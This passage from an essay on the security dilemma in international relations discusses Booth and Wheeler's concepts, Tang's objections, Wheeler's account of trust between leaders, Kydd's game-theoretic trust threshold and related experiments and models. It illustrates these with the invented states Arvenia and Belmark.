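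The drawback is that, by Booth and Wheeler's cut-off, leaders who never doubt their own view of a rival face only a strategic challenge, not a security dilemma. Acheson, for example, allowed only one reading of a Soviet objection to NATO. Yet a government that thinks like this has the blindness Butterfield described, and it probably needs the idea of a security dilemma more than a government already in doubt. Booth and Wheeler do have another term for what may happen to the government that has no doubts.

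### The security paradox

For Booth and Wheeler, a security paradox arises when governments or groups that want only to be safer alarm one another by what they say or do, so that all end up less secure. They complain that many writers confuse this paradox with the security dilemma, which is the choice that leaders face. The paradox is one possible result of choosing badly.

Separating the security dilemma from its possible bad result leaves room for leaders to choose well. If the term meant the bad result, every security dilemma would end badly by definition. Tang makes a similar point when he refuses to infer a dilemma from a self-defeating outcome, although he accuses Booth and Wheeler of misunderstanding the subject.

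Because Booth and Wheeler separate the terms, the security paradox can also continue after the security dilemma has ended. Suppose two peaceful governments each become convinced that the other is planning an attack. On Booth and Wheeler's account, they are no longer in a security dilemma, because neither is in doubt. But they keep arming and frightening each other, and both become less safe. Most people would call this a textbook security dilemma, as would Herz, so a reader who moves between authors has to check which meaning each one uses.

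Unlike the dilemma, the paradox requires that the actors seek only security. This brings it close to what Tang calls a deep security dilemma, though the two are not quite the same. Tang's category excludes the invented Belmark once its cabinet decides to seize the passes, but the definition of the paradox, read literally, could still include it because its only aim is to be safe.

### Tang's objection

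Tang's main objection is that a rival whose intentions are uncertain may still be hostile, so a definition that requires only uncertainty includes cases where the rival is an aggressor. In the version of the story where Belmark has wanted the passes from the start, Arvenia's cabinet still cannot tell whether Belmark's new divisions are there to defend or to attack, and must choose between deterring and reassuring. Booth and Wheeler would call this a security dilemma for Arvenia, but Tang would not.

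Their examples confirm that the definition is this broad. In one of them, the rival is Nazi Germany. They also argue that the leaders of both Athens and Sparta faced the two dilemmas before the Peloponnesian War, although Athens already ruled an empire and was growing more powerful.

The best reply to Tang is that leaders have to act before anyone can establish what a rival intends, so a concept for leaders has to describe their position while they are still in doubt. This reply is an inference from Booth and Wheeler's chapter, which came out a year before Tang's article and so could not answer him. They write that historians with plenty of evidence still argue about past leaders' intentions, so students should have some sympathy for people who had to decide with limited information and often very little time.

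The reply shows that the predicament is real and worth studying, but not that "security dilemma" is the right name for it. A doctor who cannot tell whether a lump is malignant faces a hard decision, but nobody would name that decision after one of the possible diagnoses. The practical danger is that someone will show that leaders are in a security dilemma in Booth and Wheeler's sense and then conclude, as Tang's definition would allow, that the rival means no harm. This would be a mistake, because they would have shown only that the leaders do not know the rival's intentions. That uncertainty is a reason to take both mistakes seriously, but it does not favor reassurance over deterrence.

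### Sensibility to a rival's fear

Booth and Wheeler want leaders to develop what they call security dilemma sensibility. This is the intention and capacity to see that fear may lie behind another state's military behaviour, and to see "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking that fear". Leaders can have it without concluding that a rival is frightened, as long as they seriously consider the possibility and are ready to act on it.

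Their example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985. In their account, he began to understand that the West felt threatened by Soviet forces and offered to eliminate the most threatening parts of Soviet deployments. This helped wind down the Cold War. Gorbachev is good evidence that some leaders can enter into the fear that others feel of them, which Butterfield had thought impossible.

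Gorbachev's case is weaker evidence that empathy is enough. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* uses his arms control policies to illustrate a different argument, that the military setting matters most. States can safely reveal their motives only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, for example, even greedy states have reason to buy defensive forces, so a peaceful state must make large concessions to distinguish itself. The two accounts are compatible, since sensibility can explain why a leader wants to make an offer, while the military setting affects how much the offer reveals and how risky it is. Gorbachev's case also shows sensibility only where it worked. The British leaders who thought Hitler's grievances were limited were also trying to see a rival's point of view, and they misjudged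 him.

### Whether states can escape

When leaders lack information, they tend to rely on general beliefs about how the world works. Booth and Wheeler describe three sets of these beliefs, which they call logics.

In fatalist logic, states can never escape security competition. Groups cannot trust one another under anarchy, so the rational policy is to mistrust everyone and take advantage when prudent. Offensive realism is the clearest academic form of this logic. A fatalist would expect the United States and China to treat every deployment in space as potentially offensive, because neither can prove that its own deployments are harmless. But someone who always assumes the worst has already settled the dilemma of interpretation, so by Booth and Wheeler's cut-off, a consistent fatalist would seem to face only strategic challenges.

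According to mitigator logic, states can dampen the competition for a time but never eliminate it. They might agree on rules of restraint, let each other observe their forces, or adopt the 1980s idea of "common security", which meant seeking security with an adversary instead of against it. Booth and Wheeler doubt that arrangements based only on self-interest will last, and quote Jervis's remark that such arrangements contain "the seeds of their own destruction".

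According to transcender logic, people made the present system and can, with great difficulty, make a different one. Its supporters disagree badly, as Booth and Wheeler admit, and their proposals range from world government to anarchism. Booth and Wheeler think the most promising version is the security community, an idea they take from the political scientist Karl Deutsch. Its members share institutions and a sense of community strong enough that each expects them to settle any dispute peacefully.

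Booth and Wheeler's main evidence is Western Europe. They claim that the members of the European Union have in effect transcended the security dilemma, because war between them has become practically unthinkable and they no longer target one another. They do not claim that this is permanent, since uncertainty remains. Under Tang's definition, a dilemma between France and Germany would be dormant rather than transcended, because both still have armies and they have no common protector that could compel them. It could in principle become active if each began arming against the other.

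The difference matters less for policy than it may seem, since both descriptions fit countries that do not plan for war with each other. A sceptic could also credit American protection and the common Soviet threat with much of Europe's peace. Wheeler (2007), in *Psychology meets international politics*, treats European integration as proof that former enemies can build trust, but warns that a new shared identity may create new security dilemmas. Outsiders could, for example, come to fear the united group more than they feared its separate members.

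### From sensibility to trust between leaders

Wheeler's later book *Trusting Enemies* (2018) examines how two hostile leaders might come to trust each other. He distinguishes trust based on calculating risks from what he calls bonding trust, which grows out of a personal relationship. In the deepest form of bonding trust, leaders stop calculating the risk that the other will deceive them. Wheeler argues that they can then read each other's peaceful signals accurately, whereas enemies usually explain such signals away.

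Security dilemma sensibility is one of two preconditions for this bond. In *Trusting Enemies*, a review of the book, van de Wetering writes that it gives leaders an intuition about whether the other side's intentions are aggressive or peaceful. The second precondition is the evidence of trustworthiness that leaders get from each other's words, tone and manner when they meet face to face. As the bond forms, leaders begin to identify with each other's interests and to see each other as human beings.

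Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) discuss the book's three cases with Wheeler in *Roundtable XI-4*. Only the American-Soviet case produced both bonded trust and an agreement, and even there George H. W. Bush kept weighing whether Gorbachev would use force in the Baltic republics. The Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, formed a bond at a private lunch in September 1998, after two meetings that had not produced one. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, then wrecked their peace process by attacking India at Kargil. In the third case, Barack Obama and Iran's Supreme Leader never met.

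Janice Gross Stein, a political scientist reviewing the book, thinks the conditions for such a bond are so demanding that the theory may apply to very little of international politics. Her counterexample is the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem. Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely, but she argues that most of Israel's senior leaders read Sadat's intentions correctly, and the two countries reached a lasting peace after hard bargaining. Wheeler answers that Begin himself did not take the visit as proof of peaceful intent, and that the treaty needed American mediation. Even if Wheeler is right about Begin, the treaty shows that enemies can make peace without a bond between their leaders.

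Keren Yarhi-Milo, the other reviewer, asks whether sensibility is a personality trait or something leaders learn from experience. Wheeler and his co-author Marcus Holmes now treat sensibility as a matter of degree. They distinguish a leader's own sensibility (inward) from the leader's belief that the other side has it too (outward). They expect to find more of it in people who trust beyond their own community, care how others see them and rely on intuition. Yarhi-Milo also notes that the theory does not explain how trust spreads from two leaders to their governments, and the attack at Kargil shows how much that can matter.

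Donald Trump's meetings with the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un show how hard it is to recognise sensibility from outside. After their Singapore summit in June 2018, Trump cancelled joint exercises with South Korea and called them "very provocative", which was how North Korea described them. Wheeler considers this a plausible sign of sensibility, though Trump also said that the cancellation would save a great deal of money. Kim held off nuclear and long-range missile tests, but a second summit failed in February 2019, and North Korea launched short-range missiles that May. Wheeler also raises the possibility of "fake bonding", in which a leader pretends to form a friendship to win concessions.

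An aggressor has a strong incentive to pretend in this way, so Tang's concern about intentions applies here too. Jervis and colleagues include Wheeler's own warning that acting on sensibility can be dangerous when the other leader has malign intentions, and that meeting in person may not reveal them. Wheeler writes that sensibility can be critical to easing a conflict when both sides would return cooperation rather than exploit it. He takes that condition from Kydd, who models how confident a leader must be that it holds before cooperation is worth the risk.

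## Kydd: how much trust cooperation requires

Andrew Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, which is the condition Wheeler sets for both sides. Kydd published his first formal model of the security dilemma in 1997, an article on reassurance in 2000 and a book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, in 2005. Booth and Wheeler describe leaders who cannot be sure whether a rival is dangerous, and Kydd asks how sure those leaders need to be that the rival is harmless before cooperating is worth the risk. His answer is a minimum probability, which depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

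### Two games

Kydd combines two games that Jervis had compared in 1978. In both, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. For the invented neighbours Arvenia and Belmark, cooperating might mean keeping troops in barracks, and defecting might mean moving them to the passes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by defecting, no matter what the other does. If Arvenia's troops stay in barracks, Belmark can take the passes. If they move up, Belmark has to move up too or risk losing its own side of the hills. So both move up, although both would have been better off if neither had.

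In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will. Game theorists also call it the stag hunt, after a story that Jean-Jacques Rousseau told in 1755. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a less valuable hare alone. A hunter has no reason to leave if he is confident that his partner will stay, but he does better to go after a hare if he suspects that his partner is about to do the same.

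The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the state receiving them.

| Outcome for the state | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Both sides defect | 2 | 2 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in the top two rows, which show whether a state would rather work with a cooperative rival or take advantage of it.

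Scholars disagree about which game the security dilemma is. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, note that some writers use the term for games like the prisoner's dilemma, but they themselves reserve it for assurance games. Their usage fits the older idea of the security dilemma better. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two states that knew everything about each other would still defect, because each would know that the other meant to exploit it. If they play repeatedly, they may cooperate, but only because each fears that the other will punish a defection later. Only in an assurance game can two states fail to cooperate purely because each is wrong about the other.

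### What each side does not know

In Kydd's model, a state is either trustworthy, with the payoffs of an assurance game, or untrustworthy, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's. Trust is the probability a state assigns to its rival being trustworthy. An untrustworthy state will always defect if the game is played once, so only a trustworthy state faces a hard choice. It can cooperate with a trustworthy rival, but if its rival is untrustworthy, the only stable outcome is that both defect.

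Kydd defines types by preferences, so he separates harmless from dangerous states differently than Tang does. In Tang's terms, Belmark became malign when its cabinet decided in year eight to seize the passes out of fear. By Kydd's definition, Belmark would still be trustworthy if it would have left the passes alone had it been sure that Arvenia would too. Some conflicts that Tang excludes from the security dilemma are therefore, for Kydd, conflicts between two trustworthy states.

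### The trust threshold

Suppose Arvenia is trustworthy, and believes with probability *t* that Belmark is too. It expects a trustworthy Belmark to cooperate and an untrustworthy one to defect. With the payoffs in the table, Arvenia can work out what each choice is worth on average:

- If it cooperates, it gets 4 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, which is 4*t*.
- If it defects, it gets 3 with probability *t* and 2 otherwise, which is 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or 2 + *t*.

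Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 4*t* ≥ 2 + *t*, that is, when *t* is at least two thirds. Arvenia should therefore defect if it is less than two-thirds sure that Belmark is harmless, even if it thinks Belmark probably is.

In general, the threshold is L/(G + L). The gain, G, is how much better it is to return a rival's cooperation than to exploit it, here 4 − 3 = 1. The loss, L, is how much worse it is to be exploited than to defect along with the rival, here 2 − 0 = 2. The threshold for these payoffs is therefore 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky write the same condition as a limit on mistrust, which here is one third.

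| Invented payoffs for a trustworthy state | G | L | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Being exploited is worth −2 instead of 0 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Being exploited is worth −7 instead of 0 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Mutual cooperation is worth 6 instead of 4 | 3 | 2 | 40% |

Much of Jervis's account of the offence-defence balance fits into this formula. When an attacker can win quickly, being caught unprepared is more harmful, so L rises. Attacking a rival that has stayed in barracks is also more rewarding, so G falls. Both changes raise the threshold. Two states can therefore trust each other as much as before and still stop cooperating because a new weapon has made a surprise attack more damaging.

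A government can therefore try to make cooperation possible either by increasing trust or by reducing how much trust cooperation requires. If Arvenia puts sensors in the passes to get five days' warning, it learns nothing about Belmark's character, but it loses less if it trusts Belmark and is wrong.

Cooperation requires both states to meet their trust thresholds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show why with a case in which everybody knows one state is trustworthy but nobody is sure about the other. If Arvenia's trust in Belmark is too low, Arvenia defects. Belmark knows this, so it defects too, even though it knows Arvenia is trustworthy.

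Enough trust does not guarantee cooperation either. If each state expects the other to defect, each does best by defecting, so mutual defection remains possible even between states that trust each other completely. Kydd sets this outcome aside, reasonably, because states that trust each other are unlikely to settle on the worse result when the better one is available. Still, reaching the threshold makes cooperation sensible only for a state that expects its rival to reason the same way.

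Going first can lower the threshold. In another version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, one state moves first and the other sees that move before replying. If Arvenia moves first and defects, Belmark will defect too, and Arvenia gets 2. If Arvenia cooperates, it gets 4 from a trustworthy Belmark and 0 from an untrustworthy one. Cooperating is worth it when 4*t* is at least 2, so Arvenia needs to be only 50% sure that Belmark is trustworthy. It needs less trust because it can no longer catch Belmark off guard by defecting.

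This advantage shrinks if Belmark may misread the move. If Belmark mistakes one peaceful move in ten for a hostile one, Arvenia's threshold is about 56%. If it mistakes one in four, the threshold is back at two thirds, and going first no longer helps.

### Signals that an untrustworthy state would not send

A state below the threshold needs evidence about its rival. Suppose Arvenia's trust is 50%, and Belmark offers to pull its rocket launchers back out of range. Suppose also that 90% of trustworthy states in Belmark's position would make this offer, but only 30% of untrustworthy ones would. (All these figures are illustrative.) Among 100 states of each type, 90 trustworthy and 30 untrustworthy ones would make the offer. Since 90 of those 120 states are trustworthy, Arvenia's trust should rise to 75%, above the threshold of 67%.

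If Belmark had not made the offer, Arvenia's trust should have dropped to about 13%, because only 10 of the 80 states that stay silent are trustworthy. If 80% of untrustworthy states made the offer, it would have raised Arvenia's trust only from 50% to 53%.

A good signal must therefore be something untrustworthy states are much less willing to do. Kydd writes in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that for reassurance to work, trustworthy states must be "more willing to take risks to attain mutual cooperation" than untrustworthy ones. His historical example is Gorbachev.

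There is good reason to expect this condition to hold. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that trustworthy and untrustworthy states lose equally if a rival exploits them. But an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit its rival, which a trustworthy state never wanted to do. So the untrustworthy state always gives up more by cooperating.

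Offensive realists reply that a workable signal hardly ever exists, because aggressors will also make a concession if it is safe, and frightened peaceful states will not make it if it is dangerous. Kydd answers that states can start small. His reassurance game has two rounds, and the first matters less than the second, so a state can take a limited risk on a minor issue and see what its rival does before anything vital is at stake.

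Suppose the first round is worth 70% as much as the second, and trust is 40%, far too low for cooperation in a single round. The totals below are what each type can expect over both rounds with the invented payoffs, assuming that a state will be taken for trustworthy only if it cooperates in the first round.

| | Cooperates in the first round | Defects in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy state** | 3.92 | 3.68 |
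| **Untrustworthy state** | 3.64 | 3.96 |

The trustworthy state does better by cooperating in the first round. It will probably lose something in that round, but if its rival turns out to be trustworthy, the two can cooperate fully in the second. The untrustworthy state does better by taking what it can immediately. Each state's first choice therefore reveals its type.

At 40% trust and with these payoffs, this works only if the first round is worth between 50% and 100% as much as the second. If it is worth less, an untrustworthy state would cooperate in the first round to gain more in the second. If it is worth more, a trustworthy state would not risk cooperating.

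A suitable range exists however low trust is, so Kydd writes that trustworthy states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". If he is right, offensive realists have drawn the wrong conclusion from their own assumptions, because rational states that fear each other can still find a signal worth sending.

But the range narrows as trust falls. At 20% trust, the first round must be worth between 22% and 29% of the second, and at 10%, between 10.5% and 11.8%. No government can measure the stakes of a negotiation that precisely, so the range has little practical use when trust is very low. A longer series of small steps might leave more room for error, but an untrustworthy state could also imitate more of them.

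### How often a spiral is tragic

Kydd calls a spiral tragic if both states in it are trustworthy. He claims that such spirals are probably "a small proportion of observed conflicts", because mistrust is often justified.

In a simple version with invented numbers, suppose 60% of states are trustworthy and every state knows this. Trust is then 60%, below the threshold of 67%, so everyone defects. If states meet at random, both are trustworthy in 36% of conflicts (0.6 × 0.6). The other 64% involve at least one state that would have exploited its rival. The trustworthy states are right to be afraid, although their fear is misplaced in the 36% of conflicts where both sides are trustworthy.

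Kydd adds that tragic spirals become rarer as information improves. In one version of his model, each state gets a report on its rival, which may be wrong, before it chooses. Suppose trust starts at 80% and each report is right 90% of the time. A trustworthy state will then cooperate unless its report is unfavorable. Two trustworthy states will come into conflict only if at least one report is wrong, and about 25% of all conflicts will be tragic. If reports are right 99% of the time, the figure drops to about 3%. Better information prevents most conflicts between trustworthy states, but it doesn't prevent the others.

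Kydd classifies the early Cold War as a spiral in which mistrust was justified. His model supports only a general expectation about conflicts, so this classification depends on the evidence about Soviet aims.

The calculation assumes that states trust each other as much as the facts warrant. Butterfield argued that they often do not, because peaceful governments mistake each other's fear for hostility. If 90% of states were trustworthy but each believed that only 60% were, everyone would still defect, and 81% of the conflicts would be tragic. So Kydd's claim is partly about psychology, and it holds if governments judge each other about right on average.

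The claim is also weaker where being exploited does great harm. With the payoffs that gave a threshold of 90%, trustworthy states will rightly refuse to cooperate when trust is 85%, but 72% of the resulting conflicts will be between two trustworthy states. Kydd's conclusion is therefore most reliable for rivalries in which misplaced trust would be painful but survivable. Where it could be fatal, even well-informed governments may often be fighting rivals that meant them no harm.

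### A test in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the reassurance game on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and assigned each one a type, "benign" (trustworthy) or "hostile" (untrustworthy). Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. They then played two rounds.

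In the second round, two cooperating benign players earned $1 each. A benign player who defected on a cooperating partner got 67 cents, two defectors got 33 cents each, and anyone who cooperated with a defector got nothing. A hostile player instead earned $1 by defecting on a cooperating partner. The first round was worth 0.2 to 2 times as much as the second. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earned 50 cents if they were right, and said how confident they were. The sessions produced 8,046 observations.

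By the formula above, these payments give a threshold of one half for a single round. Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation to give the theory its best chance. Under the model, two benign players should always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes.

The signals worked as Kydd described. Both types cooperated less in the first round as the stakes rose, but hostile players stopped cooperating sooner. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. Other players' trust rose more after a cooperative move at high stakes than after one at low stakes. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

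Players still cooperated far less than the model implies. With all levels of trust pooled, the cooperation rate for benign pairs peaked at just over 40%. At the highest starting trust it peaked at 54%, though rational players at that level should have cooperated without any signal. When trust started at one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time even at middling stakes.

Many of the players who defected seem to have been too pessimistic. In situations where benign players should have cooperated in the first round, 43% of them defected, which cost them money. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round was worth 91 cents on average and defecting was worth 65. After a partner cooperated, players who had defected themselves raised their trust by 0.19 on average, against 0.25 for those who had cooperated. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly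 less often, 65% of the time against 79%.

Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but may describe how some people behave. They think worst-case thinking is a trait of some decision-makers and that anarchy does not impose it on everyone.

This matters for the threshold because a state needs to know whether its rival will cooperate, and a trustworthy rival may be too pessimistic to do so. Suppose Arvenia is 90% sure Belmark is trustworthy but thinks only 70% of trustworthy governments would dare to cooperate. Belmark's chance of cooperating is then 63%, just under the two thirds Arvenia needs. A few pessimistic governments can therefore give all the others a good reason to defect.

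The experiment is less damaging to Kydd's claim about tragic spirals. At the highest level of trust, both players were benign in four of every nine pairs. If 46% of those pairs fell into conflict, as they did at the best stakes, and all the remaining pairs did, about 27% of conflicts would have been tragic. That is much more than the model implies, but still a minority.

It is uncertain how far the results apply to governments. Yoder and Haynes suggest that officials may be more rational than students, in which case the model would predict their behaviour better. But a cabinet risking a war has much more to fear than a student risking a dollar, and fear may make people more pessimistic. The players also could not talk to each other and met a new partner each time, whereas governments usually know a good deal about each other's past. Whether that knowledge helps cooperation depends on how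 they have treated each other.

### Doubt about weapons

In Kydd's model, states are unsure of each other's preferences but know what the weapons can do. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) reverses this. In its model, the offence-defence balance determines which game the states are playing. If offence has the advantage, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and if defence does, it is an assurance game. Each state has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the balance. The paper compares Kydd's model to the situation before the Second World War, when the problem was Germany's aims, and its own model to 1914, when the problem was what the available weapons could do.

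They find that states may never cooperate, however small the errors are and however strongly the balance favours defence. The same example can show why, since its payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 fit their conditions. Suppose the balance is a number, and offence has the advantage at zero or below. Each government's estimate may be wrong by up to one point.

1. A government whose estimate is −1 or lower is certain that offence has the advantage, so it defects.
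2. A government whose estimate is just above −1 knows that its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower than its own as higher. If it is lower, the rival will defect. So the chance that the rival will cooperate is at most about one half, which is less than the two thirds needed, and this government defects too.
3. A government with a slightly higher estimate knows all this, and faces the same calculation. It defects as well.

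The same reasoning applies to ever higher estimates. A government whose estimate is 5.5 is certain that defence has the advantage, that its rival is certain of this, and that its rival knows the government is certain. But there is a doubt further along this chain of beliefs, and in the model that doubt is enough to stop both sides from cooperating.

With errors of this kind, the argument works only if each government needs more than a 50% chance that its rival will cooperate before it cooperates itself. A government that needed only a 40% chance could risk cooperating with a rival whose estimate was as likely to be higher than its own as lower, and the argument would stop at the second step. The argument also assumes that governments follow a much longer chain of reasoning than any cabinet would. Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how others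 see them. Read that way, it is a useful warning that even a correct and shared opinion about weapons may not be enough, but it does not show that cooperation between real states is impossible.

They then ask whether diplomacy could help, modeling it as messages that don't directly affect payoffs. If only one government can send messages, from a limited set, the outcome doesn't change. If each can send one of two messages, cooperation still fails under certain conditions. The example suggests why. Even a government about to defect gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival cooperates, so it has reason to sound reassuring whatever it believes.

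According to Acharya and Ramsay, however, Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in 2004 that such talk can make cooperation more likely when states are unsure of each other's costs of arming. So whether talk helps may depend on what the two sides are unsure about.

Yoder and Haynes object that Acharya and Ramsay's model leaves out costly signals and therefore does not refute Kydd. They are right, but Kydd's signals would not obviously solve the problem either. A concession shows that a state is trustworthy, which nobody in the model doubts. The two governments lack a shared estimate of the balance that each knows the other has accepted. Joint tests or inspections might supply one, and would help more here than a concession.

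### Mistakes that only one side knows about

Acemoglu and Wolitzky keep Kydd's two types but let the states meet many times, taking turns to go first. Sometimes a peaceful move looks hostile to the other side. They find that the effect of such a mistake depends on who knows it happened.

Suppose Arvenia and Belmark are both trustworthy, each starts with 80% trust in the other, and one peaceful move in twenty looks hostile. Arvenia cooperates, but Belmark misreads the move. Trustworthy states seldom appear hostile, so Belmark's trust falls to about 17% and it defects on its next turn. Arvenia does not know about the misreading. It allows for a possible mistake by either state, but its trust still falls to about 28%, and it defects in reply. Belmark already expects this, so it learns nothing from it. Both states then defect forever, although neither wanted to.

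If Arvenia could see that Belmark had misread the move, it would understand why Belmark had turned hostile and would keep cooperating until Belmark read a move correctly. In this case, two trustworthy states always reach a lasting peace eventually. This is a good argument for hotlines and joint investigations of incidents, which let each side know how the other has interpreted an event.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, states can stay trapped forever partly because they care only about the current exchange. A state that valued the future would have reason to risk one more peaceful move to find out whether it had misjudged its rival, much as states do in the first round of Kydd's reassurance game. The model therefore probably overstates how long real states would stay trapped.

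In a third version, each generation of leaders knows what the other side did last but not how the quarrel began. The states then alternate between conflict and peace. After enough time, leaders reason that somebody must have made a mistake, so the conflict is weak evidence of the other side's character, and they try cooperating again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with the wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, which began in 1851, stopped and restarted several times before 1902, and broke out again in the 1940s before a power-sharing agreement in 1957.

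This version challenges Kydd's claim that better information makes tragic spirals rare. When mistakes are rare, an apparently hostile move is stronger evidence of bad character, so each mistake does more damage and the conflict lasts longer before leaders try cooperating again. In the example, the states try again every seven turns if one move in twenty is misread, and every thirty turns if one in a hundred is. The chance of at least one misreading between one attempt and the next therefore falls only from about 30% to about 26%.

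Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that Kydd is right about states that meet only once. States with good archives and long memories fall somewhere between that case and the one in which each generation starts almost from scratch, but even they often disagree about who started a quarrel.

### What the model leaves out

Kydd's model takes states' preferences as given, and signals only reveal them. The model can explain how a rival might discover that a state is trustworthy, but not why the state is trustworthy or how an untrustworthy one might change. A government can't use it to predict whether trade, a change of leadership or a military defeat would alter an untrustworthy rival's preferences.

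The model also assumes that a state's type never changes, which makes it hard to include Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors. A rough adjustment is possible. Suppose Arvenia is 75% sure that the present Belmark is trustworthy, and thinks there is a one in five chance that a trustworthy Belmark will have an untrustworthy government by the time it matters. If an untrustworthy Belmark is unlikely to improve, Arvenia should be only about 60% sure that the Belmark it will face is trustworthy, so it should not cooperate. Signals from the present government can do little to reduce the risk of a later change. An arrangement that would be hard for a successor to undo, such as destroying the rocket launchers instead of moving them, might help more.

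Treating a state as a single player also hides differences in trustworthiness among its leaders. Pakistan's prime minister may well have been trustworthy when he met Vajpayee, but his army chief attacked at Kargil. An Indian analyst using Kydd's model would have had to ask whether whoever controlled the troops was trustworthy.

Finally, nobody knows the values to put in the formula. A hawk and a dove can both accept it and disagree about trust, about how bad it would be to be exploited, and about how many aggressors would send a given signal. But using it requires them to specify which of these they disagree about. An analyst who opposes an arms agreement because they distrust the rival should change their mind if the rival makes a concession that aggressors rarely make. One who opposes it because cheating would be catastrophic should be more interested in inspections. Historians can sometimes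 learn more about past rivalries, because the archives may show how a government ranked the possible outcomes and what it believed about the other side.

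## Judging intentions: four disputed historical cases

Historians can read a government's private papers, but its rivals at the time mostly see its army, its budget and its speeches. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, argues that behaviour alone rarely reveals a security dilemma, because hope of gain and fear of loss can lead to the same hostile act. He adds that if it did, states could presumably recognise their predicament and would try to deal with it.

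Intentions can also change, as Belmark's did, so an Arvenian analyst's correct judgment of Belmark in year six would have been dangerously wrong in year eight.

Some scholars have therefore looked for something easier to judge, either whether the two sides' interests really conflict or whether each side ultimately wants security. Tang rejects both substitutes.

### Whether the conflict is an illusion

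The economist Kenneth Boulding distinguished real incompatibility between nations from illusory incompatibility, which exists only because they misjudge each other. Jervis took up the idea in the 1970s, and Alan Collins treated illusory incompatibility as a mark of the security dilemma. On this view, a rivalry qualifies if both sides could have what they want but don't know it. Arvenia and Belmark met this test in year six, when each wanted only to be left alone but feared that the other wanted more.

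Tang replies that two harmless states can have a real conflict of interest and still be in a security dilemma. Suppose a river on their border supplies 100 units of water a year, and each country needs 60. Better understanding would not remove the 20-unit shortage. The two could ration the water or pay for a reservoir, and neither plans to take the river by force. But each fears that the other might, so both send troops to the dam. If the fear went away, they would still have to bargain over the water, but they could do it without the troops.

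The criterion of illusory incompatibility also includes cases that Tang would exclude. Belmark's cabinet decides that the country can never be safe without the passes, but it is wrong, because Arvenia has no plan to attack. The incompatibility is therefore illusory, even though Belmark is now preparing to seize Arvenia's land.

Jervis has since come close to Tang's position on real disputes. He writes that the sides in a security dilemma may have real disagreements, but the main obstacle to settling them is each side's fear of being exploited by the other. An analyst should therefore look at why negotiations fail. If the river talks collapse because neither side will withdraw its troops first, that is evidence of a dilemma, whereas a collapse because Belmark insists on all the water is evidence of something else.

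Two states that want only security can still have a real conflict of interest. Suppose each feels safe only with an army 10% larger than the other's. If Arvenia has 100,000 troops, Belmark wants 110,000, so Arvenia wants 121,000, and no pair of numbers satisfies both. Jervis calls a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would settle for security but cannot both have it at once (Tang uses "deep" to mean only severe). Jervis thinks such rivalries contain no missed opportunities for radically better relations. Finding that both states want only security therefore doesn't show that reassurance would end their rivalry.

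### Security as a motive

The other substitute is to ask what a state ultimately wants. Glaser bases his account of the security dilemma on motives, dividing adversaries into greedy and insecure states. Taliaferro (2000) also focuses on motives in *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, arguing that anarchy gives states a reason to expand only under certain conditions. He argues that states often expand anyway because their leaders wrongly believe that aggression is the only way to be safe.

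Tang objects that nearly every state wants security, so the motive cannot distinguish the dangerous states from the rest. John Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, even explains Hitler's attempt to conquer Europe this way, as a gamble that made sense at the time because a state that dominates its region is safer. Few historians would accept this account of Hitler, but almost any conqueror can claim to be seeking security, and some do so sincerely.

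Glaser would reply that a state can be both greedy and insecure, and that its rival can make use of this. He thinks such a state still creates a security dilemma for its rival, though a weaker one. Suppose Belmark covets Arvenia's railway junction, which is worth 3 to it. A war would cost it 5, and ending its fear of Arvenia would be worth another 4. Belmark would not attack from greed alone, but it would attack from greed and fear together, since 7 is more than 5. Arvenia could buy weapons that raise the cost of war to 8, but if they also raise the value of ending the fear to 6, Belmark will still attack, because 9 is more than 8. If Arvenia can instead reassure Belmark until ending the fear is worth only 1, Belmark will not attack. Reassurance would fail if the junction were worth 6 to Belmark, which would then attack however safe it felt.

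Some insecure states, however, cannot be reassured by any concession their neighbours could accept. Jervis cites Henry Kissinger's view that revolutionary regimes are disruptive because they are too insecure for anyone to reassure. Trying to conciliate such a state, Jervis writes, would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. Knowing that a rival acts out of fear is therefore useful only if one also knows what would make it feel safe.

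### Whether there must be aggressors

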